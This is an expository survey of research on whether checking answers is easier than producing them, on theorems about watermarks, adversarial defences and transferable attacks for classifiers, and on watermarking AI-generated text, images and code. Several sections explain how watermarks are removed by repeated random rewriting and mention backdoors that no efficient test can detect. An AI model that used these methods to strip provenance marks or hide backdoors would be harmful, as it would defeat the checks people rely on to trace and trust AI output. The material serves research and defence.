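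Their argument treats the model as an agent that believes a given answer is valid with probability v. When asked for a right answer, the agent gives that answer with probability v × a, where a is how readily it would say the answer if it were valid. When asked for a wrong answer, it gives the same answer with probability (1 − v) × b, where b is how readily it would say the answer if it were invalid. If a and b are equal, dividing the first probability by the second cancels them and leaves v/(1 − v), the odds that the answer is valid.

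Suppose the agent is 99% sure that both gases are noble, with a = b = 0.4 for helium and 0.001 for oganesson. It names helium 39.6% of the time when asked for a noble gas and 0.4% of the time when asked for something else. For oganesson, the figures are 0.099% and 0.001%. The ratio is 99 for both gases, although the agent names helium 400 times as often. Real models don't have such orderly beliefs, and developers seldom train them to give wrong answers on request. Even so, training models to make this corrected score match their verdicts raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 points over the best earlier method.

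### Evidence against a general advantage for checking

Davidson and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which Qwen-2 models showed no gap between producing and checking answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. They suggest that the models had seen these facts often enough for the two abilities to converge. This explanation fits their own results, but nobody knows how often the facts appeared in the models' training data.

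The difference in method may also have contributed. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, and a model can show a large gap on supplied answers but none on its own. Suppose GPT 5.4 produced basketball scores and kept only those it then accepted. The share of right scores would rise from 50% to 87% if it rejected its own wrong scores as reliably as the supplied ones, but would stay at 50% if it accepted its own wrong scores as often as its right ones.

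Training can also narrow the gap between producing answers and checking them. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The method used the last answer as a reference instead of labelled solutions. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on average across three benchmarks, and the average gap shrank by 26% to 40%.

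Other work suggests that producing can be the stronger ability. In 2023, West and colleagues proposed the "Generative AI Paradox", the idea that models can produce expert-like work that exceeds their understanding of it. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that training teaches models to reproduce such work directly, whereas people usually need basic understanding first. Davidson and colleagues reply that West and colleagues studied a different class of task from factual recall, but leave open why the gap changes direction. Qwen2.5-7B showed a modest reversal of the same kind. It answered about one in seven MATH questions correctly while being unable to judge all the options for them.

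*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, are consistent with themselves. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve it. Some models often failed to choose that option. The model may have rewritten the question badly or solved it badly, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Consistency varied widely between models, and their scores on the original questions didn't explain the variation.

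More consistent models weren't more accurate either. On medical cases, they repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. With only ten models, this correlation can't show that consistency causes mistakes. But a model that approves everything it writes is perfectly consistent, even when its medical advice is wrong.

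## Watermarks and defences for classifiers, and where their proofs stop

The errors measured in language models arose without anyone trying to cause them, but someone who gains from a model's mistakes can search for inputs that produce them. Theorists study this as a game between two parties with limited computing power, one choosing inputs and the other answering them. They have proved general theorems about such games for classifiers. The proofs treat a disagreement between two solvers as evidence of an error, and that step fails when an input has several good answers.

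The main results come from two papers with the same first author, who is named Grzegorz Głuch on one and Greg Gluch on the other. Głuch and colleagues presented their theorem at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Gluch and colleagues released the current version of their paper in October 2026.

### A watermark as a game

Suppose a company trains a classifier f that labels photographs of animals, and later suspects that a rival's service runs a copy of it. The company can only send photographs to the service and read the labels that come back. To prepare for this, the company can give f a *backdoor-based watermark* by training it to mislabel a secret set of photographs. A copy of f repeats these errors, whereas an independently trained model should label the photographs correctly.

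Głuch and colleagues turn this into a game between an owner, Alice, and a party who answers her queries, Bob. Alice produces a classifier f and a batch of queries. Bob receives both, since a thief would have f, and returns a label for each query. For a small error level ε, the watermark has to meet four conditions:

- **Correctness:** f mislabels at most a share ε of ordinary inputs, so the watermark doesn't spoil the product.
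- **Uniqueness:** some Bob with as much computing power as Alice can label the queries with an error of at most 2ε. Alice would otherwise accuse people who had trained their own models.
- **Unremovability:** every Bob below a lower size limit mislabels more than 2ε of the queries, even though he holds f and may alter it.
- **Undetectability:** a Bob below that limit can hardly tell the queries from ordinary inputs, so he can't give them special treatment.

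With ε = 1% and 200 queries, Alice would accuse Bob if he got more than four labels wrong.

Unremovability can't hold against every Bob as large as Alice, because uniqueness requires at least one such Bob to succeed. The watermark therefore identifies a party without the resources to label the queries independently. In the watermark that Głuch and colleagues construct for one family of tasks, Bob's size limit is too low for him to learn a good classifier. That guarantee doesn't cover a thief who has the resources to train a model but would rather steal one.

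### Defences and transferable attacks

In an *adversarial defence*, Bob trains and publishes f, and Alice then chooses inputs meant to make it fail. She may send any inputs, whereas much of the research allows only small changes to ordinary ones. Bob can raise an alarm if he suspects an attack. Again, f must have a low error on ordinary inputs, and Bob must rarely raise the alarm on them. The main condition, *soundness*, is that for every Alice below a size limit, either f mislabels at most a fraction 7ε of her inputs or Bob raises the alarm.

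Gluch and colleagues give a simple example in which the inputs are whole numbers, and every number from some unknown threshold upwards has the label 1. Say the numbers run from 0 to 999. Among Bob's training examples, the largest number labelled 0 is 412 and the smallest labelled 1 is 431. He publishes a model that labels every number from 413 upwards as 1. The model can be wrong only from 413 to 430, because the examples determine the label of every other number. Bob therefore flags those 18 numbers, which are 1.8% of the total. If Alice makes the model err on half of her inputs, Bob flags at least half of them, however much computing power she has.

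In a *transferable attack*, Alice chooses inputs without seeing any model. Every Bob below a size limit must mislabel more than a fraction 2ε of them and be unable to tell them from ordinary inputs. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Alice could meet the first by sending bizarre inputs, which Bob can't label but recognises as bizarre, and the second by sending ordinary inputs, which he labels correctly.

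A task with no transferable attack does not necessarily have a defence. If there is no such attack, every Alice fails against some Bob, but it may be a different Bob for each Alice. A defence requires a single Bob who withstands every Alice.

### The three-way theorem

Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence and a transferable attack. The guarantees below omit constant and logarithmic factors, and S is the size of the circuit available to the stronger party.

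| Scheme | Who has to succeed | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | an owner of size S | every Bob smaller than √S |
| Adversarial defence | a defender of size S | every Alice smaller than √S |
| Transferable attack | an attacker of size S | every Bob up to size S |

The proof uses a zero-sum game in which Alice picks a circuit that produces a classifier and queries, and Bob picks a circuit that answers queries and may raise the alarm. Bob scores on Alice's queries if he labels them well or raises the alarm, and on ordinary inputs if he labels them well without raising it. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a best random mix of circuits. Richard Lipton and Neal Young later showed that a nearly best mix needs only a few circuits. The square root in the theorem being proved appears because about √S circuits, each of size about √S, are enough, and together they fit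 into one circuit of size S.

If Bob's expected score is high, his mix can be made into a defence. If it is low, Alice has queries that small Bobs can neither label well nor detect. These queries form a watermark if some Bob as large as Alice can label them, because uniqueness then holds, and a transferable attack if no such Bob can.

The guarantees are weak in absolute terms. For the watermark, an honest party of Alice's size passes her test with probability at least 87.5%, but a small Bob holding a stolen model may pass with probability up to 79%. The outcome may also differ from one input length to the next. The proof doesn't give a practical way to find any of the three schemes, since the number of circuits in the game grows exponentially with their size. Głuch and colleagues suggest that iterative methods for solving large games, with neural networks in place of circuits, could find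 them in practice.

The paper also offers a rule of thumb for defenders. If a task has a defence, about T² operations are enough to build one against an attacker who can run T operations. For example, about a trillion operations would be enough against an attacker who can run a million.

### The encrypted example

Głuch and colleagues show that transferable attacks exist by constructing a task whose inputs are points on a circle. A hidden line through the centre divides the circle into two halves, labelled +1 and −1. Half of the inputs are visible points with visible labels, and the other half are encrypted points with encrypted labels. The encryption is *fully homomorphic*, meaning anyone can compute on the encrypted data without decrypting it and get an encrypted result. Bob can learn where the line is from the visible points, and the encryption lets him run his classifier on the encrypted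 ones too.

Alice also learns the line, with an error of about ε. Half of the inputs she sends are ordinary visible points, and the rest are encrypted points close to the line. Bob may use far more computing power than Alice, on the order of 1/ε² compared with her 1/ε, but his error on ordinary inputs will still be at least about 10ε². With ε = 1%, that is only 0.1%, but his mistakes can all lie near the line, where Alice's encrypted points are. He mislabels about 10% of those, or about 5% of all her inputs, which is above the 2ε limit of 2%. If the points were visible, Bob would notice how many were close to the line.

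The same label can be encrypted in many ways, so an encrypted point has many valid answers, and the example is a generative task by the definitions used here. Głuch and colleagues describe it as easy for generation and hard for verification. Bob can produce a valid encrypted label by running his classifier under the encryption, but an efficient checker for such labels would reveal information that the encryption is meant to hide.

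Since the three-way theorem is about classification, the example left open whether a task with unique labels can have a transferable attack. Gluch and colleagues found such a task, using only ordinary public-key encryption. Each ordinary input contains a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit, and the correct label is the encrypted bit. Bob can always label ordinary inputs correctly by reading the visible bit. For her attack, Alice chooses the two bits independently, so the visible bit is right only half the time. If an efficient Bob could do noticeably better on her inputs, or tell them from ordinary ones, he would have broken the encryption. They also show how to extend the inputs of any yes/no classification task so that it has such an attack, without changing the label of any ordinary input.

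Transferable attacks always involve some hardness of this kind. Głuch and colleagues prove that if a task has a transferable attack, its ordinary inputs and the attacker's inputs follow two very different distributions that efficient tests can't tell apart. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom generators from such pairs of distributions, but that construction may not work here because producing these inputs requires labelled examples from the task. The result still implies that only computationally complex tasks can have transferable attacks.

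### Why neither player may consult the ground truth

In all these games, Alice and Bob receive correctly labelled examples, but they can't ask for the label of an input of their choice. If Bob could consult the ground truth h, he could answer every query x correctly with h(x), so no watermark could be unremovable and no attack could transfer. Every task would also have a defence, since Bob could compare f's labels with the true ones and raise the alarm if too many were wrong. The three-way theorem would then be trivially true. Being able only to check whether a label is correct would help Bob just as much, because there are only two labels to try.

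In a generative task, a quality oracle Q would take the place of h. Suppose f is now a model that writes summaries, and Bob has to return a good summary for each of Alice's reports. With Q, he can find out that f's summary is bad, but he still has to find a good one among 10⁸⁰⁰ possible texts. Unremovability can therefore remain a meaningful requirement even if Bob has Q. Głuch and colleagues suggest studying a definition of this kind, and note that Zhang and colleagues had already given Q to the party that tries to remove a watermark from generated content.

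Not all the other conditions hold as easily. Unremovability covers a Bob who returns f's answers, so f must do badly on Alice's queries. A Bob with access to Q can check those answers, see that too many are bad and conclude that the queries aren't ordinary. The definition would thus have to drop undetectability or require it only against Bobs without Q. An adversarial defence would be as trivial as before, because Bob only has to check f's answers and raise the alarm when they are bad. Access to Q makes a condition trivial when Bob can meet it by checking answers, but not when he has to produce a good one.

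### An attack or a defence

Gluch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defence, so the watermark isn't needed as a third possibility. The attack is run by an Alice of size about S and works against every Bob smaller than about √S. The defence is run by a Bob of size about S and works against every Alice smaller than about √S. Gluch and colleagues call this difference in resources a *quadratic gap*.

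Small Bobs make mistakes on a watermark's queries and can't tell them from ordinary ones. If Alice sends the queries without f, Bob has even less information. Under the NeurIPS definition, these queries counted as a transferable attack only if they also defeated every Bob as large as Alice. The newer definition requires them to defeat only small Bobs, so a watermark always provides a transferable attack.

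A two-way theorem therefore already followed from the three-way one, but its guarantees were too weak to be very useful. Suppose an attack has to make every small Bob err on at least 10% of its inputs. Under the older argument, Bob's rate of flagging Alice's inputs could differ from his rate for ordinary inputs by up to 80 percentage points, which would reveal the attack. The new proof lowers that limit to one point. If the task has a defence instead, the new proof lowers the limit on f's error on undetected attacks from 44% to 25%.

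The newer paper also defines defence differently. Bob publishes a flagging rule along with f, but keeps the rule's random choices private. The rule may flag ordinary inputs often, as long as it flags Alice's inputs at a different rate. With the numbers above, the proof guarantees a difference of only 0.005 percentage points, which could take millions of inputs to notice.

### What a disagreement proves

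The new proof also uses a zero-sum game. If Bob wins it, he has a random mix of circuits that will either label a small attacker's inputs well or flag them at an unusual rate. He publishes a model f trained in the usual way and keeps this *second solver* for his flagging rule, because the second solver's guarantee covers only attackers who can't see its random choices. A private coin toss decides whether the rule flags the inputs that the second solver flags or those that it labels differently from f.

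Suppose the second solver is right on 90% of the inputs in Alice's batch and f is right on 50%. Then the second solver is right and f is wrong on at least 40% of the inputs, so their labels differ on those. Suppose also that on ordinary inputs f is right 99% of the time and the second solver 90%. Their labels can differ only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 11% of the time. The comparison therefore flags Alice's inputs at a rate at least 29 percentage points higher than ordinary ones. Because the coin selects this comparison half the time, the average difference is at least 14.5 points.

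The three-way theorem depends on the same comparison. With ε = 1%, Bob raises the alarm if f and the second solver disagree on more than 3% of a batch. On ordinary inputs, f errs about 1% of the time and the second solver at most 2%, so Bob does not raise the alarm. If f errs on more than 7% of Alice's batch while the second solver errs on at most 2%, they disagree on more than 5%, and Bob raises the alarm.

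Bob doesn't have to know which of two conflicting labels is right, only that they can't both be.

Now suppose the task is to summarise reports. The second solver always writes a good summary, while f does well on ordinary reports but fails on half of Alice's. Since good summaries of the same report rarely match, the two outputs differ on nearly 100% of both ordinary reports and Alice's. Bob can therefore no longer tell from the rate of disagreement whether f is under attack. He would have to judge f's summary directly, but he has only examples of good summaries to go by.

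This doesn't prove that the two-way theorem is false for generative tasks, since a different proof might work. To show a case where it fails, Gluch and colleagues had to construct a generative task with neither a transferable attack nor a defence, and their construction works only when the gap is slightly less than quadratic.

### A generative task with neither

The task is based on a long computation that nobody can speed up much, even with many processors, because each step needs the result of the one before. Each input has a *level*, ℓ. It contains ℓ, the state of the computation after ℓ steps, and a short proof that this state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. For an input at level 10,000, any proved state from level 10,100 up to a fixed maximum is valid, so there are many valid answers. Half of ordinary inputs are at level 1, a quarter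 at level 2, and so on. Half of all inputs are encrypted with a fully homomorphic scheme, which hides their level from anyone without the key.

Bob can answer any input Alice sends if he does some work after receiving it. He takes the state in the input, runs the computation for another √ℓ steps, where ℓ is the input's level, and extends the proof. For an input at level 1,000,000, he would run 1,000 more steps. If the input is encrypted, he does the same under the encryption, allowing for the highest level Alice could have reached. She can't produce a valid input at a level far beyond the number of steps she can run, so if she can run about S steps, Bob needs roughly √S. No Alice of size S can therefore defeat every Bob of size about √S, which rules out a transferable attack.

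An adversarial defence fails because Bob has to publish his model before he sees Alice's input. He can run about S steps during training and store some of the states in the model, which is enough for nearly all ordinary inputs. But the definition also limits the model's computation per input. In this theorem that limit is well below √S, so the model can't run the extra steps a high-level input needs.

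The proof that every published model has a weakness starts from a low-level input and feeds each of the model's answers back in as the next input. Each answer raises the level ℓ by at least √ℓ, so about 2,000 answers are enough to pass level 1,000,000. The model must fail at some point, because otherwise it would provide states that neither Bob nor Alice had enough time to compute. Alice can encrypt the input on which it fails. Bob can't use his rule to distinguish this input from an ordinary encrypted one, and he has no defence against it.

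This argument doesn't cover the case where Bob has hidden a stronger model inside f that works only on encrypted inputs. To rule that out, Alice must test f on encrypted inputs and read its answers. Gluch and colleagues therefore use *identity-based* encryption, in which each identity has its own key, and include keys for some identities in the examples. With this change, they prove that any published model of the permitted size errs on nearly a quarter of Alice's inputs or more.

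Bob could try to rescue the defence by running the extra steps inside his flagging rule and comparing the result with f's answer. In classification, this works for any defence that computes after seeing the input, and turns it into one that publishes its model in advance, because a difference between the two labels shows that one is wrong. In this task, a difference doesn't show that, because states at levels 10,100 and 10,250 can both be valid answers to the same input. Bob can't check f's answer to an encrypted input directly either. He can run the check under the encryption, but the verdict is then encrypted too, so he can't tell whether f's answer is valid even though he can produce a valid answer himself.

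### What the construction depends on

Gluch and colleagues use the term *active adversarial defence* for a defence that computes after the input arrives. Their theorem gives a formal example in which extra computation at this stage makes a system more robust. They compare this result with 2025 experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, in which language models generally resisted attacks better when they spent longer reasoning.

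The comparison is limited because Bob's procedure in the proof answers with a separate computation that doesn't use the trained model at all, rather than by running the model for longer. The advantage also depends on the limit on computation for published models. If a published model were allowed about √S operations per input, Bob could publish the whole procedure. Experiments with image classifiers have been less encouraging. Gluch and colleagues cite 2022 tests by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra computation on each input. When the attacks took this extra computation into account, none of the defences did better than a fixed model, and all of them needed more computation to run.

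The proof also needs several cryptographic assumptions:

- identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, including a version whose cost per operation doesn't grow with the length of the computation
- a *non-parallelising language*, meaning a problem that takes many steps in sequence however many processors are available
- *incrementally verifiable computation*, which provides short proofs that anyone can extend one step at a time.

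Nobody has proved that all of these exist. Gluch and colleagues didn't try to find the weakest assumptions that would be enough.

### Detection and mitigation

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) compared two ways to defend a model once it is in use. *Defence by detection* means recognising adversarial inputs, and *defence by mitigation* means doing extra work to answer them correctly. They proved that the two are equivalent for classification, and constructed a generation task that can be defended by mitigation but not by detection.

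That version assumed, among other things, digital signatures and short proofs that reveal nothing about what the prover knows beyond the claim being proved. The 2026 version uses the same components in a task whose levels count signatures instead of steps. An input at level ℓ comes with a proof that someone knows ℓ different signatures, and a valid answer must prove knowledge of at least ℓ + √ℓ. Signatures come only from examples, so the main limit is data rather than time. If Bob trains on a million examples, he can answer any input from an Alice who has seen up to 250,000, using only 4,000 new examples after the input arrives. But if he has to publish his model in advance, an Alice with far fewer examples than he used for training can defeat it.

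Głuch and colleagues cite the 2025 result as a case where verification is strictly harder than generation, treating detection as verification and mitigation as generation. The match isn't exact, because detection means judging an input and verification means judging an output. But the two are closely related in classification, where Bob can detect an attack by comparing f's labels with better ones.

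Mitigation can also succeed without detection when an attacker has trained the model. Earlier work had shown how to plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model can find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can sometimes still get correct answers from such a model, depending on the structure of the ground truth. Suppose the correct output is a linear function h, so that h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r) for every r. The user can choose r at random, ask the model about x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Even if x triggers the backdoor, these two random inputs probably won't. This doesn't conflict with the equivalence that Gluch and Goldwasser proved for classification, because in their setting the defender trains the model and has no reason to plant a backdoor in it.

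### Two open questions

In the theorem about classification, a party of size S faces opponents smaller than about √S, while in the counterexample for generation the opponents may be somewhat larger than √S. The two results therefore don't show that classification and generation differ when the size gap between the party and its opponents is the same.

Gluch and colleagues leave two questions open. One is whether every learnable generative task has a transferable attack or a defence when the stronger party has a quadratic, or at least some polynomial, advantage. The other is whether some classification task has neither when the advantage is less than quadratic. The existing proofs don't extend to either case. The disagreement check in the two-way theorem works only with unique labels. The counterexample requires several valid answers, because with unique labels the same check would turn Bob's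 active defence into one he could publish in advance.

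## Watermarks on generated content

A watermark on generated content is a pattern in the text or image itself that only someone with the right key can detect. It lets the model's owner recognise a single output without querying the model. A language model can produce such a pattern when summarising a report because there are many good summaries, and it can favour some over others. A classifier's correct label leaves no room for a hidden signal, so its owner has to hide a watermark in the model's errors.

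### How a watermark works

A watermarking scheme has a modified model that adds a signal to its outputs and a detector that checks for it. In a text watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random part of the vocabulary, the "green list", for each new token. The model makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens. If each list contains half the vocabulary, 200 tokens of ordinary text include about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above average, which happens by chance in fewer than one text in 50,000. Image generators can hide signals in slight changes to an image's fine detail.

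A detector can miss marked content or flag content that the model didn't produce. Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate, ε_pos, as an upper limit on the chance that a randomly chosen key makes the detector flag any given output. Because the key is random, the definition covers human writing without assuming anything about how people write. The rate has to be low, since a detector with a 1% rate would wrongly flag 50 of 5,000 essays that students wrote themselves.

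Only someone with the key can run the detector in a *secret-key* scheme, while anyone can run it in a *public* scheme. Zhang and colleagues prove their theorem for secret-key schemes. The result also covers public schemes, since those give more information to a person trying to remove the watermark.

A watermark can be detected with low error rates and still be easy to remove. For example, if a model ended every answer with "This text was generated by an AI model", the sentence would be easy to detect and easy to delete. A *weak* watermark survives a specified set of changes, such as copying the text or replacing a few words. A *strong* watermark survives any change an efficient remover can make without markedly reducing quality.

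### Quality compared with what?

The phrase "without a loss of quality" in the definition of a strong watermark needs a quality function to have an exact meaning. Anyone can remove a watermark by replacing the text with gibberish, so the definition must rule out some replacements, and the quality function determines which. Any watermark that survived copying would be strong if every change counted as a loss, while none would be strong if all texts had the same quality, because gibberish would then be an acceptable replacement.

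One option is to measure how close the new text is to the original. Zhang and colleagues instead use the quality oracle Q(x, y), with the prompt as x. A student who hands in a generated essay wants a good grade and doesn't care whether the essay resembles the model's first version. In their definition, a remover who starts with a marked output y succeeds by finding an output y′ that the detector doesn't flag and for which

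Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

A more lenient version allows a small loss γ. With γ = 0.05, the remover could replace an essay graded 0.80 with one graded 0.75.

The better measure depends on the watermark's purpose. A teacher checking whether students wrote their own essays needs a watermark that survives thorough rewriting. Someone tracing a text to its source may care only about close copies, not other essays on the same topic.

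### The impossibility theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong watermark is impossible under three premises. Someone removing the watermark doesn't need to have the key or even know which scheme the owner uses.

The remover must be able to evaluate Q, at least for outputs about as good as the model's own.

There must also be a way to make small random changes to an output, each with at least probability ε_pert of leaving it at least as good. Repeated changes must be able to lead from any good output to any other without passing through a worse one. A technical condition rules out changes that only repeat a fixed cycle. Under these conditions, the result hardly depends on the starting output after enough changes. The number of changes needed is called the *mixing time*.

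Finally, the detector must have a low false positive rate.

Every good essay on a topic can be treated as a point in a network, with a line between two points if one small change turns one essay into the other. The remover starts at the marked essay and moves along the lines at random, using Q to reject any change that would make the essay worse than the original, so the final essay is at least as good. The process is like shuffling a deck by swapping two cards at a time. After enough swaps, the order carries no information about how the deck began. Likewise, after enough changes, the final essay depends on the network and not on the marked essay. Because the key had no part in creating the network, the detector treats the final essay like one by someone who never saw the marked essay, and the chance of a flag is at most about ε_pos.

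In the simplest version of the theorem, removal succeeds with a probability of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, or 45% when ε_pos is 10%. The probability is halved because this version assumes good connections only among outputs of at least median quality, and the marked output may fall below the median. A fuller version extends the assumption to lower-quality outputs and raises the probability close to 90%. No removal method can guarantee more than 90%, since the detector may flag even an unrelated text 10% of the time.

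The number of changes the remover has to try is proportional to the mixing time divided by ε_pert. The theorem doesn't give the mixing time for real essays. If it were extremely large, the argument would still be valid, but no efficient remover could try that many changes.

The remover uses Q only to reject harmful changes. If small changes always preserved quality, the remover wouldn't need to judge anything.

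In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks and two image watermarks. Average detection scores fell below the usual threshold for a 5% false positive rate, and GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals.

### Outputs that are hard to judge

The premise that removers can judge quality rests on the maxim that checking an answer is easier than producing one, or at least no harder. Zhang and colleagues say they assume this without formal proof. If it is true, improvements in AI should help removers more than owners.

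The maxim fails for some tasks, such as producing two encryptions of the same bit. The theorem doesn't apply to these tasks, so it doesn't rule out a strong watermark for them, but that doesn't mean one exists. In this example, a strong watermark is impossible because a remover can throw away the marked pair and encrypt a bit twice, without having to judge any output. A strong watermark therefore requires a task that the owner can do and the remover can't.

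Digital signatures provide an artificial task of this kind. Suppose a valid output is any message correctly signed by a bank. The bank can choose messages that contain a hidden pattern and sign only those. Anyone can check a signature with the bank's public key, so the remover can judge quality perfectly. But the premise about small changes fails, because changing a message invalidates its signature and only the bank can sign a new one. A remover who has seen only marked messages can't produce a valid unmarked message, so the watermark is strong.

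Zhang and colleagues defend that premise by arguing that watermarking requires a similar freedom, because an owner can hide a signal only by choosing among many good outputs. The signature example shows that the owner can have this freedom even when someone trying to remove the watermark doesn't. With ordinary writing, both have it, because anyone can change a word in an essay.

### Prompts with one good answer

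A prompt that asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format may have only one good answer. The model then has to give that answer whatever the key is, so its output can't carry a watermark.

A model also can't reliably watermark its answers when a prompt has only a few good ones. Suppose a prompt has N good answers. For a random key, the detector flags each one with probability at most ε_pos, so it flags at least one of them with probability at most N × ε_pos. If the false positive rate is one in a million and there are 1,000 good answers, a model that gives only good answers can produce a marked one at most 0.1% of the time. To mark nearly all its answers, it needs prompts with about a million good answers or more.

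Zhang and colleagues use this limit in a thought experiment inspired by a 1985 result of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. Suppose a prompt has a million good essays as answers. A function h assigns each essay y a number that looks random, and someone adds a condition to the prompt that h(y) must lie in the lowest millionth of its range. On average, one good essay meets the condition. A model capable enough to find that essay would have no other essays to choose from, so it could not embed a watermark through its choice.

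One essay meets the condition on average, but there is a 37% chance that none does and a 37% chance that exactly one does. The larger difficulty is finding such an essay. Anyone who can compute h can check the condition, but a model relying on trial and error would have to write about a million good essays to meet it. With 10¹⁰⁰ good answers, the search would be hopeless. The thought experiment therefore assumes a model that can produce whatever it can check. Zhang and colleagues didn't use it in their tests, and noted that models in November 2023 couldn't compute even simple functions of this kind.

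### Is there a quality oracle for programs?

*Disappearing Ink* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that the theorem doesn't apply to computer programs because nobody can build an adequate quality oracle for them. Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result on halting, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

Testing is a practical substitute, but it can take more work than writing the program. *Disappearing Ink* cites EvalPlus, which generated about 1,000 additional test inputs for each programming task, with a limit of one hour per task. EvalPlus also had correct solutions to compare with, which a remover may not have.

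A remover can avoid this by rejecting all doubtful programs, but it can then reach only some of the good programs, so the theorem's conclusion no longer follows automatically. A watermark could survive if every program the remover could reach carried it.

Current watermarks on programs don't survive in this way. Many rewrites are certain to preserve what a program does, so someone who removes a watermark using only those rewrites needs no quality oracle. Zhang, Li and colleagues replace the missing premise with *distribution consistency*, the assumption that within each group of programs that can be rewritten into one another, the detector's scores have the same distribution as among programs in general. Under this premise, they prove that enough rewriting defeats every watermark that depends on short sequences of tokens, as the green-list design does.

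They tested the premise on 1,620 groups and found no significant departure from it in 96% of them, close to the 95% expected if the premise were true for every group. But with only 30 samples per group, the test could miss small departures. Rewriting had a clearer effect on detection. A detector that guessed would score a marked program above an ordinary one 50% of the time. After rewriting, the detector's rate fell outside 40% to 60% in only 9 of 1,280 results.

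Other watermarks might still work even though these failed. *Disappearing Ink* sketches one that hides the signal in a program's choice of library functions, which ordinary rewriting doesn't change. For example, "isna" and "isnull" do the same thing in the data library pandas, so a program can use either. Swapping such functions safely requires knowledge of the library. The scheme is untested, and the watermark would be easier to remove if someone compiled a long list of equivalent functions.

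### Measuring the premises

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) measured how well real judges and changes meet the theorem's premises for ordinary text. They had the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B write news articles, stories and educational texts under three watermarking schemes. They then applied seven kinds of random change to the texts, ranging in scale from single words to whole documents.

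To test mixing, the researchers took two texts written for the same prompt and repeatedly changed one of them, up to 1,000 times for the smallest changes. They then asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the changes had removed all trace of the original text, the model would have been right half the time. Llama-3.1-70B identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and stronger models identified it in the remaining 53.

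The texts hadn't mixed, but removing a watermark doesn't require full mixing, because a story can still be traceable by its plot after its wording has lost the watermark signal. In a separate removal test, the same kinds of change removed 26.1% of the watermarks on average.

Unreliable judges were a more direct problem for people trying to remove watermarks. Harel-Canada and colleagues had people compare 795 changed texts with their originals, and checked whether automatic judges agreed with them about which changes had preserved quality. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o trained for the purpose, had an F1 score of 77.4%. This score combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Llama-3.1-70B, judging changes to text from its own watermarked version, reached 66.9%. The researchers used a cheaper judge in the removal test, and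 people found that about a third of the changes it approved had harmed the text.

Human reviewers also compared texts that had lost their watermarks with the originals, and judged about 60% of them worse. Counting only removals that preserved quality, the average success rate fell from 26.1% to 10.5%. This lower rate varied from 0% to 49% across the 21 combinations of watermark and type of change. These figures are rough, since ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts per combination.

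Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that checking is not easier than producing for current models. They suggest that language models are trained mainly on finished texts and rarely on drafts with critical comments. The experiment shows that the judges were unreliable, but it doesn't compare their judging with their writing on a common scale. Detecting whether a small change has slightly harmed a text may also be harder than telling a good essay from a bad one. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that better judges could make watermark removal more effective.

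They also question whether small changes can connect all good texts. Suppose *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story. Changing one into the other a sentence at a time would probably produce a muddle halfway, so the good texts may form separate "islands".

Zhang and colleagues proposed giving little weight to isolated outputs that a model would almost never write, but that doesn't help if the model might well write either story. Someone removing a watermark from *Star Wars*, however, needs only an unmarked version of *Star Wars*, not *The Lord of the Rings*. There should be plenty of unmarked versions if the detector's scores vary as much within the *Star Wars* island as elsewhere. *Disappearing Ink* assumes this property, distribution consistency, for programs. The theorem's proof therefore fails when there are islands, but the watermark may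 still be removable.

### Guarantees against limited changes

In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, slides for an MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) list three responses to an impossibility result: weaken the definition of security, weaken the adversary, or find new assumptions. Much of the theory of watermarks weakens the definition by requiring a watermark to survive only limited changes.

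*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) measures changes by *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The detector must still recognise a marked text if this distance is at most a fixed share γ of the longer text's length. With γ = 10% and texts of 200 tokens, the watermark has to survive up to 20 edits. This requirement doesn't depend on the quality of the edited text, so it covers 20 edits that ruin a text but not a good rewrite that takes 150.

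*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) presents a watermark that provably survives edits to a limited share of the text, if the text is unpredictable enough. Under a cryptographic assumption, the watermark is also *undetectable*, meaning that no efficient observer without the key can tell marked text from ordinary output. The guarantee against edits weakens quickly as text becomes more predictable. Halving the unpredictability required per token cuts the share of edits the watermark is guaranteed to survive by a factor of about 128, and the bound on detection time also grows steeply.

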